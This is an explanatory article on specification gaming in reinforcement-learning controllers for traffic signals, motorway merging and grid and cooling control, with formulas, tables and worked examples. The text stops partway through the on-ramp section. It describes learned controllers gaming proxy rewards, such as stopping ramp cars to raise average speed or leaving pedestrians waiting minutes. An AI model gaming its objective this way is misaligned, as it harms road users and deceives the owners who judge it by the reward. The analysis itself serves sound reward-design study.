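# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning for traffic and infrastructure control

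## What a learned controller does and what counts as gaming its objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that brings the highest total. Programs trained this way have beaten top professionals at Go and poker, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists data centres and fusion reactors among the physical systems where the method has since been used. Researchers have also trained such programs to time traffic signals, set the speed limits on motorway signs, switch power lines and run cooling plant. In each case the number is a proxy for what the owners want, and a program can raise the number while serving them worse. Engineers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

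### The loop at a four-arm junction

A learned controller at a crossroads repeats the same routine every few seconds, starting with an observation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the observation consists of the number of vehicles standing in each approach lane and how long the current green has lasted. Cameras or connected vehicles supply the counts. A policy, usually a neural network, uses the observation to choose an action. The lights change or stay as they are, traffic moves, and the controller receives its reward and the next observation. Engineers call this a closed loop because the action affects what the controller observes next.

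The actions available to the controller differ from study to study. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026), the controller picks one of four sets of green lights every 20 seconds, with 3 seconds of amber at each change. It also picks lane markings, which brings the number of possible actions to 36. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the order of the greens is fixed and the controller decides only how long the present one lasts. *CROSS* (2026) lets the controller show any set of greens next and skip those that aren't needed. This saves time when an arm of the intersection is empty, but it can also leave a side road on red for a very long time, which a fixed order with a maximum green time prevents.

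The reward can be very simple. In the 20-second example it is +1 if the number of vehicles getting through has gone up since the last decision and −1 if it has gone down. A single reward matters little, though, since the controller's training aims at a sum over the future:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Choosing γ therefore means deciding how far ahead the controller should look. The same study sets γ at 0.99. With a decision every 20 seconds, a reward 23 minutes away then counts for about half as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a reward would lose half its weight after little more than two minutes, and a tailback that took ten minutes to form would count for about 4% as much as an immediate one.

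Traffic is random, so the same policy receives a different total reward each day. Training adjusts the policy only to increase the average of this total, written J(π) for a policy π. If the reward leaves out pedestrians' waiting time, training does not account for it except where it is correlated with something the reward includes.

### Signals, grids and cooling plant

A signal controller works in stages, a stage being a set of green lights that can safely show together, such as those for both straight-on movements of a north–south road. (Most of the learning literature, including *VissimRL* (2026), calls this a "phase".) Each stage has a minimum green time. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) calculates it by dividing the length of the pedestrian crossing by the average walking speed, so a 15-metre crossing at 1.2 metres a second would need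 12.5 seconds. Conflicting greens are separated by a clearance time of yellow, often followed by a moment of red on all sides. The US signal rules, in the edition that Wisconsin DOT publishes, recommend a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds and forbid varying it from one cycle to the next within a timing plan. The red that follows may be extended if a detector predicts that someone will run the light, but the controller may not shorten or omit it. A policy therefore may not decide the clearance time, and every change of stage takes up time. A controller that switched at each 20-second decision would spend roughly a seventh of the day on yellow.

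The operator of a power grid has to keep every line below its thermal limit. Current heats a line and makes it expand, and a line that stays overloaded for too long fails or disconnects. Engineers measure line loading as the current divided by the limit, so a loading of 1 means the line is full. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) explains that the power a failed line was carrying moves to other lines, which may then fail too. Keeping every loading below 1 is therefore not enough. If two identical parallel lines are each loaded at 0.6 and one trips, the loading on the other rises to 1.2. The operator must therefore also meet the (N-1) criterion, which requires the rest of the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. Operators check this by simulating the loss of one element at a time, and the European Commission's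 *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires them to run such an analysis at least every 15 minutes.

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), the cheapest remedies for an overload are switching a line in or out and changing how lines connect inside a substation, both of which reroute power. Cutting off customers is the remedy to avoid. Learned grid controllers mostly use the cheaper remedies, and some act only occasionally. The controller in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) does nothing until the highest loading on the grid passes 0.95.

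A cooling controller in a data centre or large building sets variables such as the temperature of the chilled water, the speed of pumps and fans, and the number of chillers running. The owners want a low electricity bill and every room within its temperature limits. Switching off a chiller cuts power use at once, but the heat builds up over the following minutes, so a reward based only on current conditions favours switching off too many chillers.

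### Gaming, in words and in symbols

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their first example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. They attribute this to a faulty specification, since the learning algorithm worked as it should. They also count the training environment as part of the specification, so a policy that exploits a fault in a simulator is gaming too. The problem also occurs in newer systems. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases, most of them first-hand from the researchers involved, and the later ones concern large models trained on internet data.

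Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea into symbols. Let R₁ be the true objective and R₂ the proxy, with J₁(π) and J₂(π) the average discounted sums that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and the true objective form a hackable pair if the proxy ranks at least two of the available policies in the wrong order. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy can never make the true result worse.

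The +1/−1 proxy reward from the junction can favour a policy that does worse on the true objective. Suppose there are queues on every arm and the owners want as many vehicles through as possible. One policy clears 13 vehicles in every interval. Its throughput never changes, so it earns neither +1 nor −1. Another clears 10, then 11, 12 and 13, before dropping back to 10 and repeating the cycle. It earns +1 three times for every −1, a gain of 2 every four intervals, but clears an average of only 11.5 vehicles per interval. This follows from the reward formula alone and doesn't show that training would find the second policy.

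Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective, with two exceptions. One is a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, and the other is the useless case in which either the proxy or the true objective gives all policies the same score. The result holds because a policy's average total reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy receives it, which is a linear function of those frequencies. When two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. If the choice is instead among a finite list of policies, such as a dozen approved timing plans, there is always at least one safe proxy that distinguishes some of the plans without ranking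 them all exactly as the true objective does, though the theorem does not guarantee that the designer's proxy is safe.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition also covers harmless pairs of proxy and true objective, such as a pair that qualifies because of an excellent policy with a low proxy score that training would never find. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find this definition too restrictive and use a base policy for comparison instead. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true objective under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy achieves less of the true objective than the base policy did. For a city, the natural base policy is the existing signal timing plan, so an engineer can apply the definition. However, it is lenient, because a controller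 that exploits a loophole does not count as reward hacking if it still outperforms a bad existing plan.

In practice, a controller is gaming its reward if the written reward goes up while the true objective goes down.

### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty proxies into three kinds and illustrate each of them with traffic.

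A proxy can include everything the owners care about but give some of it the wrong weight. In Pan and colleagues' example, the city wants short journeys and little hard acceleration, which burns fuel, but the reward gives acceleration too little weight. This risk is common because, according to *VissimRL*, most studies of learned signal control reward a weighted mix of several measures. Thresholds also introduce weights. In *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025), the penalty for a queue is proportional to its length, with an extra multiplier once the queue passes a "heavy congestion" mark. If the multiplier is 3 and applies from 20 vehicles, one road with 20 waiting vehicles incurs a penalty of 60, while three roads with 19 each incur a total of 57. The controller is therefore penalized less for 57 waiting vehicles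 than for 20. That may be right if a queue of 20 blocks the junction behind it, but it is plainly wrong if a queue of 20 causes no particular problem.

The proxy can also measure a different quantity from the one intended. Congestion might mean long journeys or low average speed, which occur together in ordinary traffic. But a controller can raise the average speed by holding a few cars still on an on-ramp, which makes those cars' journeys longer.

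The reward can also cover too few roads. Measuring speed on every road is expensive, so a city might measure it only on motorways. The controller then gains by keeping traffic off the motorway, which moves congestion to local streets where speed isn't measured. The reward can also cover too little time, such as only the rush hour.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards across traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and a video game, and in five of them performance on the true objective fell. It fell in one of the four cases where the reward had the wrong weights, three of the four where it measured a different quantity from the intended one, and the only case where it measured too narrow a scope. Nine cases are too few to rank these kinds of error, and one of the three wrong-weight cases counted as harmless, in the video game, also lost true reward when training ran longer.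 Still, on this evidence a designer should probably worry first about what the reward leaves out or replaces, and only then about the weights.

### Four failures that look alike from outside

Suppose a city switches on a learned controller and people on a side street complain that they now wait six minutes at a red light. Gaming is one of four possible causes, and each needs a different fix.

| Failure | Written reward | True objective | Observation that identifies it |
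|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Rises | Falls | A separate measure of the true objective gets worse as the reward climbs, in conditions like those of training |
| Failure to learn | Low or stalled | Poor | The policy scores below a simple fixed timing plan on the written reward itself |
| Distribution shift | Good in training, usually worse in use | Good in training, worse in use | The policy does well again when engineers put it back into training conditions |
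| Unsafe exploration | Drops with the harmful action | Drops with the harmful action | The harm follows trial actions and stops when engineers freeze the policy |

If the controller is gaming its objective, its own log will show excellent results. Only a measurement that is not used to compute the reward, such as sampled journey times that include the side street, can expose the problem. Fixing it requires a better reward, because more training on the old one makes the problem worse.

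When a controller fails to learn, the log shows it directly, and more training or a better algorithm helps. But poor learning can also hide a bad reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a stronger one finds, and so behave more as the designer intended. A reward that caused no trouble with one neural network may therefore still be exploited by a larger one.

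Distribution shift is the likely explanation if roadworks have sent twice the usual traffic down the side street and the policy was not trained on such a load. Engineers often look for it by checking whether the controller's observations fall outside the range of the training data, but gaming can also produce such observations. Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies which game a proxy tend to drive the system into states that the base policy rarely reached, such as cars standing indefinitely on a ramp in their traffic simulation. Putting the old timing plan back for a day gives a fair indication of the cause. If the unusual observations persist, conditions outside the controller have changed, and if they stop, the controller was producing them.

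A broken sensor can also make the two-curve test wrongly suggest gaming. If a detector in the side street fails and registers no queue, a queue-based reward jumps while the real wait grows, even though the policy has not learned to exploit anything. The old timing plan would get the same false increase in reward from that detector, which is another reason to run it for comparison.

Unsafe exploration arises only while a controller is still learning. The controller has to try an action to find out what it does, and some trials turn out badly. The reward may be sound, since it drops when the harm occurs and teaches the controller not to repeat the action, but by then the harm has been done. In Grid2Op, a widely used simulator for grid control, a blackout just ends the run and the next one starts, but the same trial on a real grid would leave customers without power.

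## Choosing what to reward at a traffic signal

The owners of a traffic signal want everyone to get through the junction safely and without a long wait. Roadside sensors measure only parts of this, such as the number of stationary cars, and the designer must choose which parts to reward. Most designers have chosen measures of cars. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 studies of learned control across several junctions and found only two whose reward also covered people outside cars, such as pedestrians. The most common reward was queue length alone.

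### Seven candidate rewards

*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for the first six rewards below. In them, q is the queue in one lane, τ the waiting time of one vehicle, s its speed, s_max the highest speed allowed and δ the length of a time step. W_t is the total waiting time (or delay) at decision t, and Σ is a sum over all lanes or vehicles.

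| Reward | Formula | Sensors needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −Σ q | Induction loops in the road | How long each vehicle has stood there; vehicles that crawl |
| Waiting time | −Σ τ | Cameras that follow individual vehicles | Time lost while slowing down or crawling |
| Delay | −Σ δ(1 − s/s_max) | The speed of every vehicle | Who bears the delay |
| Change in waiting or delay | W_(t−1) − W_t | As for waiting or delay | Waiting in mid-run, if later rewards count in full |
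| Average speed | Mean of s/s_max | The speed of every vehicle | How many vehicles there are, and how long a stopped one has stood |
| Throughput | Vehicles through since the last decision | A counter beyond the stop line | All waiting |
| Pressure | −(upstream queue − downstream queue) | Queue detectors on both sides of the junction | How long anyone has waited |

Penalizing queue length every second adds up to penalizing total waiting time. If each stationary car adds 1 to the penalty every second, a car that waits 40 seconds adds 40. A designer can instead add, every second, the time each car has waited so far. The same car then adds 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820, and a car that waits 80 seconds adds 3,240, about four times as much for twice the wait. Both versions are called waiting-time rewards, but the second penalizes long waits much more heavily, so whoever approves a controller should ask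 which one it uses.

Average speed is calculated across vehicles at one moment. If nine cars are travelling at the speed limit and one is stopped, the average is 90% of the limit, whether the stopped car has waited ten seconds or ten minutes. Rewarding average speed has caused little trouble at ordinary junctions, but it has failed badly at a motorway on-ramp.

A weighted mix of measures sets an exchange rate between them. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* uses

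r = −0.7 × min(waiting/200, 1) + 0.2 × min(speed/20, 1) − 0.1 × min(fuel/100, 1),

with waiting in seconds and speed in metres per second. Under these weights, an extra metre per second of average speed makes up for almost 3 extra seconds of average waiting. The caps matter too. Once the average wait reaches 200 seconds, the first term can't fall any further, so the controller loses nothing by letting a bad jam get worse. Designers add caps to keep training stable, but this one switches off the penalty when the junction needs it most. Alemzadeh, Moslemi and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Traffic Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a more general complaint about mixed rewards, which is that they are very sensitive to the weights and often don't aim directly at total travel time.

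### Pressure, and a rule with a proof behind it

Pressure comes from max-pressure, a control rule that Pravin Varaiya published in 2013 and that involves no learning. For each movement through the junction, the controller subtracts the queue on the road ahead from the queue waiting to enter it, then gives green to the stage with the highest total. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go straight on into a road where 10 are already queuing, while 5 cars in a side street have an empty road ahead. The pressures are 2 and 5, so the side street goes first. A queue-based rule would have sent the 12 cars into the back of another queue.

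Varaiya proved that the max-pressure rule has maximum stability, meaning that it is stable under every level of demand that any permissible controller could handle. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) defines a controller as stable if the long-run average of the total queue stays below some finite number. The proof tracks a single quantity that grows with the queues and shows that, on average, it can't keep rising.

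The theorem depends on simplifications. *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay* (2022) points out that the original model lets a road hold any number of cars, so a queue never backs up and blocks the junction behind it. *LightSim* (2026), which describes a fast traffic simulator, reports that the standard rule also loses much of the junction's capacity when each signal change takes a few seconds. It found that switching only when the gain in pressure outweighs the lost time avoids the problem. The rule can still outperform fixed timings. In simulations of an arterial road taking extra traffic from a freeway, *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) found an average total queue of 75 vehicles under max-pressure and 200 under the fixed plan.

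Learned controllers such as PressLight and MPLight later used pressure as a reward. The stability guarantee does not automatically carry over to them, because it covers a controller that always picks the stage with the highest pressure, and a trained network may not. Stability also does not protect individual drivers from long waits. A single car in a side street adds 1 to the pressure however long it stands there, so it can wait through one main-road green after another while the average queue stays short.

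### The Manchester comparison

Differences between published results are hard to attribute to the reward, because each team also uses its own junction, traffic and learning algorithm. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues kept these fixed and changed only the reward. They modelled a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and calibrated the model with 3.5 months of flow and journey-time data from cameras at the site. (Similar controllers have since run real traffic there.) The controller chose between a green for the main road and a green for the side roads. After the minimum green time, it could either extend the current stage by 0.6 seconds, repeatedly and without limit, or start changing to the other stage.

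The researchers trained ten controllers for each of twelve rewards. They tested each controller in 300 scenarios, 100 at each of three demand levels: 1,714, 2,117 and 2,400 vehicles an hour. The middle level is about the peak observed at the site, and the highest is slightly more than the junction can serve. For each reward, they kept the best of the ten controllers and scored it on the average time vehicles spent stationary. The model did not include pedestrians.

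| Reward or rule | Low demand (s) | Medium demand (s) | High demand (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, multiplied by estimated demand | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Delay | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Stopped time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in delay | 8.27 | 13.48 | 22.54 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
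| Throughput | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.32 | 9.51 | 21.33 |
| Conventional vehicle-actuated control | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.9 |

Rewarding average speed worked best at every level of demand. In light traffic the choice of reward hardly matters, since serving the longest queue comes within 0.2 seconds of the best learned controller. In heavy traffic that gap is 7 seconds, and a poor choice of reward makes the learned controller worse than the city's existing conventional one.

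Because the table shows only the best of ten controllers for each reward, it makes the less reliable rewards look better than they are. A reward that produces one good controller and nine bad ones would look fine, so a builder who uses the table to choose a reward should expect to train several controllers and select among them.

The oddest result is that rewarding low stopped time, the measure used to score the controllers, led to more of it than rewarding short queues did (26.27 seconds against 16.21 in heavy traffic). Gaming is an unlikely explanation, because the reward and the test measure nearly the same thing. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that queues and speeds are easier to learn from because they describe a single moment, while waiting times depend on what happened earlier. They also note that a speed reward penalises creeping forward in congestion, which a stopped-time reward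 does not count.

The discount factor of 0.8 may also have contributed. It made a reward ten decisions ahead count for only 11% as much as an immediate one, and ten extensions last 6 seconds. With such heavy discounting, a controller gains little reward by increasing waiting now to reduce it half a minute later.

### Is the change-in-waiting reward gamed?

Seven earlier studies had used the change in delay as their reward, and in Manchester it did poorly. So did the change in stopped time. Simple algebra seems to explain why. With r_t = W_(t−1) − W_t, the rewards over a run of T decisions add up to

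(W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W_(T−1) − W_T) = W₀ − W_T.

The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are summed, so a controller could let people wait for 25 minutes of a half-hour run without lowering its total reward, provided it cleared the junction by the end.

But this holds only if later rewards count in full. With a discount factor g below 1 and a long run, the total becomes

W₀ − (1 − g)(W₁ + gW₂ + g²W₃ + …).

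The sum in the second bracket is the discounted total of all the waiting. W₀ is the same for every policy and 1 − g is a positive constant, so the change reward ranks policies exactly as a plain penalty of W_t would, which closes the loophole. The same conclusion follows from a theorem recounted in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026). Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding a term of the form gφ(new state) − φ(old state) to a reward never changes which policy is best. If φ is −W, the change reward is such a term plus a small penalty on waiting.

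The poor result in Manchester may therefore be a failure to learn and not a case of gaming. The controller's neural network received 12 seconds of detector history, so it could not distinguish a car that had stood for 15 seconds from one that had stood for 90, although releasing the second car lowers the total waiting time by six times as much. Much of the reward would have been unpredictable from the network's inputs. This is a plausible explanation for the poor result, but the study did not test it.

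The algebra includes W once per decision, but the public experiences waiting in seconds, and decisions in Manchester varied in length. A 0.6-second extension was one decision, and so was a full change of stage with its clearance time and minimum green. If a change takes 12 seconds, W enters the sum once during the change but 20 times during 12 seconds of extensions. The reward is therefore not equivalent to penalising waiting evenly over time, and a distorted objective remains a possible second cause.

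A newer experiment, reported in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026), largely removes this complication because its controller decides every 5 seconds, with a discount factor of 0.99. This time, rewarding the change in waiting gave the shortest average wait of all the rewards, 4.4 seconds, while the plain waiting penalty gave 320.1 seconds. Algebraically, these two rewards should favour almost the same policy, so such a large gap suggests that the difference arose in training. The three runs with the plain penalty all ended with the same average queue, 79.8 vehicles, as if each controller had settled into a fixed behaviour such as holding a single green.

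*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, shows that gaming and poor learning can look alike. In its small grid world, a program can end its run by entering a pit. When the pit gave a reward of 5, the best policy was to stay out, but an under-trained program went in. Its authors at first mistook this for reward hacking. When the reward was 20, entering the pit was the best policy, and the program learned it in all ten runs.

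Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, describe two tests for choosing a reward at a junction. Their goal was low CO₂ emissions, so they checked whether training brought each candidate reward close to the best value that any controller achieved on it, and whether emissions fell as the reward rose. Rewarding low emissions directly passed the second test by definition but failed the first. The controller stopped improving after about one episode, and its traffic emitted more CO₂ than traffic under a controller trained on speed. A reward for gentle braking failed the second test because emissions tended to rise with it, with a rank correlation of 0.505 across training episodes, where −1 would be ideal. The controller may have avoided braking by keeping cars at a standstill with their engines running, though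 the study doesn't report this. Engineers can run both tests in any simulator that records the true objective alongside the reward.

### Throughput and the length of an action

Throughput was by far the worst-performing reward in Manchester. When a junction is below capacity, every car that arrives eventually leaves, so the number of arrivals determines the total and the controller can barely affect it. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, a simulation of a junction in Kuwait, the fixed-time, vehicle-actuated and learned controllers each served about 36,225 vehicles over 24 hours, within five of each other, while their average delays ranged from 27 to 51 seconds.

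The full reward in that study combined throughput with penalties for queues and waiting. When its author rewarded only throughput, average delay rose from 27.81 to 76.61 seconds, compared with 49.11 seconds under fixed timing. He attributes the increase to the controller no longer having any useful basis for dividing up the green time.

The reward formula suggests that the Kuwait controller may have learned to game its reward rather than failed to learn. It chose how long each green lasted, between 15 and 60 seconds, and was rewarded for the vehicles served in that time, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.995 per decision. At the junction's average flow, a controller that always chose 60 seconds would serve about 26 vehicles per decision, against 7 or 8 for one that always chose 15. Its discounted total reward would be roughly three and a half times as high, even though both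 served the same traffic. With 60-second greens, each approach would be red for 192 seconds out of every 252, and a car arriving at a random moment would wait about 73 seconds on average, close to the measured delay of 76.61 seconds. The match could be a coincidence, and the study reports no green times for this version.

In Manchester the same flaw would have had the opposite effect, because the longest available action was a change of stage. If a change takes 12 seconds and lets 7 cars through, each change earns a reward of 7, while an extension of 0.6 seconds earns about 1 at most. The controller would gain by switching at every opportunity, even though much of the hour would then go to clearance times.

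A follow-up at the same junction, Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton's (2020) *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, provides indirect evidence for this. They tried dividing the queue penalty by the length of the action. Because a queue is measured at a single moment, the division reduces the penalty for long actions, which should again encourage constant switching. Average vehicle waits rose from 7.87 to 14.57 seconds in normal traffic and from 19.80 to 38.04 seconds in the heaviest. The throughput reward gave similar waits of 18.71 and 39.24 seconds. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton say that most rewards other than speed depend on the length of the stage, but they don't report how often the lights changed, so it remains an inference that constant switching caused the longer waits. A designer can avoid the problem by making all decisions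 equally long or by discounting according to elapsed time.

### Adding pedestrians

The follow-up introduced a third stage, in which all traffic stops and people can cross. It tested 30 rewards. Each was a weighted sum a × (vehicle reward) + b × (pedestrian reward) with a + b = 1, and for the rewards that proved sensitive to the weights the authors tried b = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 by hand. These are some of the average waits in normal traffic:

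| Reward or rule | Weight on pedestrians | Vehicles (s) | Pedestrians (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | Equal | 8.20 | 15.37 |
| Queue length | Equal | 7.87 | 16.47 |
| Waiting time | Equal | 7.80 | 41.05 |
| Waiting time | 0.95 | 8.26 | 19.00 |
| Delay | Equal | 6.39 | 849.52 |
| Delay | 0.95 | 7.92 | 26.21 |
| Throughput | Equal | 18.71 | 23.60 |
| Throughput | 0.95 | 26.28 | 101.07 |
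| Vehicle-actuated control | – | 10.62 | 38.36 |

Judged only on vehicle waits, the delay reward with equal weights was the best of all 30, but pedestrians waited 14 minutes on average. Each test lasted half an hour. If pedestrians arrive at a steady rate and nobody ever crosses, their average wait by the end is 15 minutes, so this controller hardly ever gave them a green light.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton report that such controllers "converge for vehicles only". They give waiting times but not the reward totals that would show whether this was gaming or a failure to learn.

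Changing the weights helped in some cases and made others worse. When the reward was throughput, raising the pedestrian weight from 0.5 to 0.95 quadrupled the pedestrians' wait, which fits the idea that the number of people crossing carries almost no information about how long they waited. A weight that works in normal traffic can fail when demand grows. When the reward was delay adjusted for demand, with a pedestrian weight of 0.95, pedestrians waited an average of 49 seconds in normal traffic and 425 seconds in the heaviest. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton prefer speed and queue length partly because these needed no such tuning.

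The printed formula for the speed reward adds the pedestrian waiting term where it should subtract it, which would reward the controller for keeping people at the kerb. The short pedestrian waits suggest that the code subtracted it. The term is also capped, so beyond a certain total, further pedestrian waiting does not change the reward.

### What an average hides

All the comparisons so far use average waits, and an average can improve while some people wait much longer. Suppose 95 cars on a main road each wait 20 seconds and 5 cars on a side street each wait 30. The average is 20.5 seconds. A new controller cuts the main-road wait to 14 seconds and raises the side-street wait to 120. The average falls to 19.3 seconds, although the longest wait has quadrupled. A controller trained to minimize total waiting time would learn to make this trade. Whether that counts as gaming depends on whether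 the city wanted only the lowest average or also wanted nobody to wait two minutes.

Averages can also leave out the worst-affected people. In the experiment by Mundane and colleagues, the controller trained on the plain waiting penalty had the shortest average travel time, 22.6 seconds, but its average wait was 320.1. The two figures can't describe the same vehicles. The travel time presumably covers only the cars that got through, and this controller served 381 cars, while the one trained on the change in waiting served 656.

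A reward based on queue length also ignores how many people are in each vehicle. A bus with 40 passengers adds only 1 to the queue, so the reward favours releasing two cars with one person in each over releasing the bus.

Other measures can expose these problems before a controller goes into service. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports the 99th percentile of waiting times and the longest unbroken period in which any approach had an average wait above 60 seconds. The second measure is more reliable for detecting long waits on small side roads. If a road carries half a percent of the traffic, every driver on it could wait ten minutes without changing the 99th percentile.

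### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to penalise the square of each wait. In the side-street example, the sum of squares rises from 42,500 to 90,620, so the new controller now scores worse than the old one instead of better. The "queue squared" reward in the first Manchester study squares the total queue over all lanes, so queues of 10 and 0 receive the same penalty as queues of 5 and 5. Squaring each lane's queue separately gives a penalty of 100 for the first pair and 50 for the second. Penalising squared waits also requires sensors that follow individual vehicles, and it gives enormous weight to rare events. One car that breaks down at the stop line for ten minutes adds as much to the penalty as 900 cars that each wait 20 seconds.

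Some researchers reward fairness directly. According to *FairSCOSCA* (2026), earlier learned controllers have used the longest delay of any vehicle, or the variation in waiting times. The longest delay depends on a single vehicle, so for most of its decisions the controller gets no feedback about the others. Variation is zero whenever all vehicles wait equally long, so a controller can score perfectly while making everyone wait three minutes. Rewarding fairness does not always increase travel time, and *Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem* (2023) reports a reduction.

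Counting people instead of vehicles gives a full bus more weight than a car. Zhang and colleagues simulated three junctions in Melbourne and penalised their controller for the number of people delayed at each moment, whether on foot, in cars or on buses. In off-peak traffic, the controller cut total personal delay by 37% compared with a standard fixed plan, and the average pedestrian wait fell from 317 to 77 seconds. Another learned controller in the same test reduced the pedestrian wait to 46 seconds, but with 156 seconds of delay per vehicle instead of 98. Zhang and colleagues think their controller favoured vehicles because the people in them far outnumbered those on foot. Weighting everyone equally can thus still leave a small group waiting while a larger one gets the green. The method also needs an estimate of how many people each vehicle carries. It counts a vehicle as delayed only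 below 5 km/h, so a bus crawling at 6 km/h adds no penalty.

A vehicle's mass is easier to measure. Mundane and colleagues multiplied each vehicle's speed by its mass, mainly to reduce the emissions from stopping heavy vehicles. A 12-tonne bus then counts as eight cars whether it is full or empty, an 8-tonne lorry counts as more than five cars, and a motorcycle counts as about an eighth of a car.

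Researchers have extended max-pressure in similar ways. *OCC-MP* (2024) gives priority to buses and cars carrying more people, and its stability proof still holds for isolated junctions. *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (2024) proves that both vehicle and pedestrian queues stay bounded. However, a bound on the average queue does not limit how long any one person waits.

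Only a limit on red time does that. The Manchester controllers had none, since they could extend a green indefinitely. A limit reduces capacity, however. Suppose each change of stage takes 5 seconds of clearance and the side road's minimum green is 7 seconds. Serving the side road requires two changes, so it takes 17 seconds from the main road. If the side road may be red for at most 90 seconds, this happens every 97 seconds and uses 18% of the time, even when only one car is waiting. A limit of 180 seconds reduces this to 9%.

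Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, trained controllers with three such rules: a maximum time for any green, a maximum number of consecutive skips for any stage, and a similar limit on skips for each individual light. Together, the first two limit how long a red can last. With greens of at most 60 seconds and at most three skips, a stage could stay red through four other greens, or about four minutes. The controller learns to respect these limits but is still able to break them. Training penalizes violations and raises the penalty until their expected discounted total falls below a threshold, so a policy can satisfy that condition and still occasionally leave a driver at a red light for longer than the rules allow.

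## When a harmless measure turns harmful: the highway merging experiments

Average speed was the most successful reward at the Manchester junction, but on a simulated motorway it led a learned policy to stop cars on the on-ramp and leave them there. Pan and colleagues reported this in 2022, and later researchers have tested remedies on the same simulation. The policy drives cars and does not control signals, but a signal controller could also hold cars on the ramp if it operated a ramp meter, a traffic light that releases cars onto a motorway a few at a time.

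### What the cars did

The simulation runs on Flow, a program that adds learned drivers to SUMO. Most cars follow a standard formula for human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car ahead. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the rest, based on the position and speed of each of those cars and the cars directly in front of and behind it. Cars on the ramp have to merge into traffic on the main road.

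The true objective was short commutes with little acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with the average speed of all cars. Pan and colleagues trained policies on this proxy with neural networks of many sizes, then scored each policy on the true objective.

Policies with small networks let the ramp cars join, which slowed the main road slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to brake for merging traffic, so the average speed rose. But the average commute got longer, because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

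The switch from merging to blocking happened suddenly at a certain network size, where the proxy reward jumped and the true reward fell sharply. An engineer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

The study doesn't explain why the small networks missed this strategy. Standing still is simple, so a small network could presumably represent it. It may be harder to discover, because the gain appears only if the ramp car stays stopped. A car that brakes briefly lowers the average speed and still makes others slow down when it merges.

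### When blocking pays

Stopping some cars can raise the average speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 44 cars on the road and the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 44 travel at 24 metres a second. If four ramp cars stop instead, the other 40 can travel at 30 metres a second, so the average rises to 40 × 30 ÷ 44 = 27.3 and the proxy reward increases by 14%.

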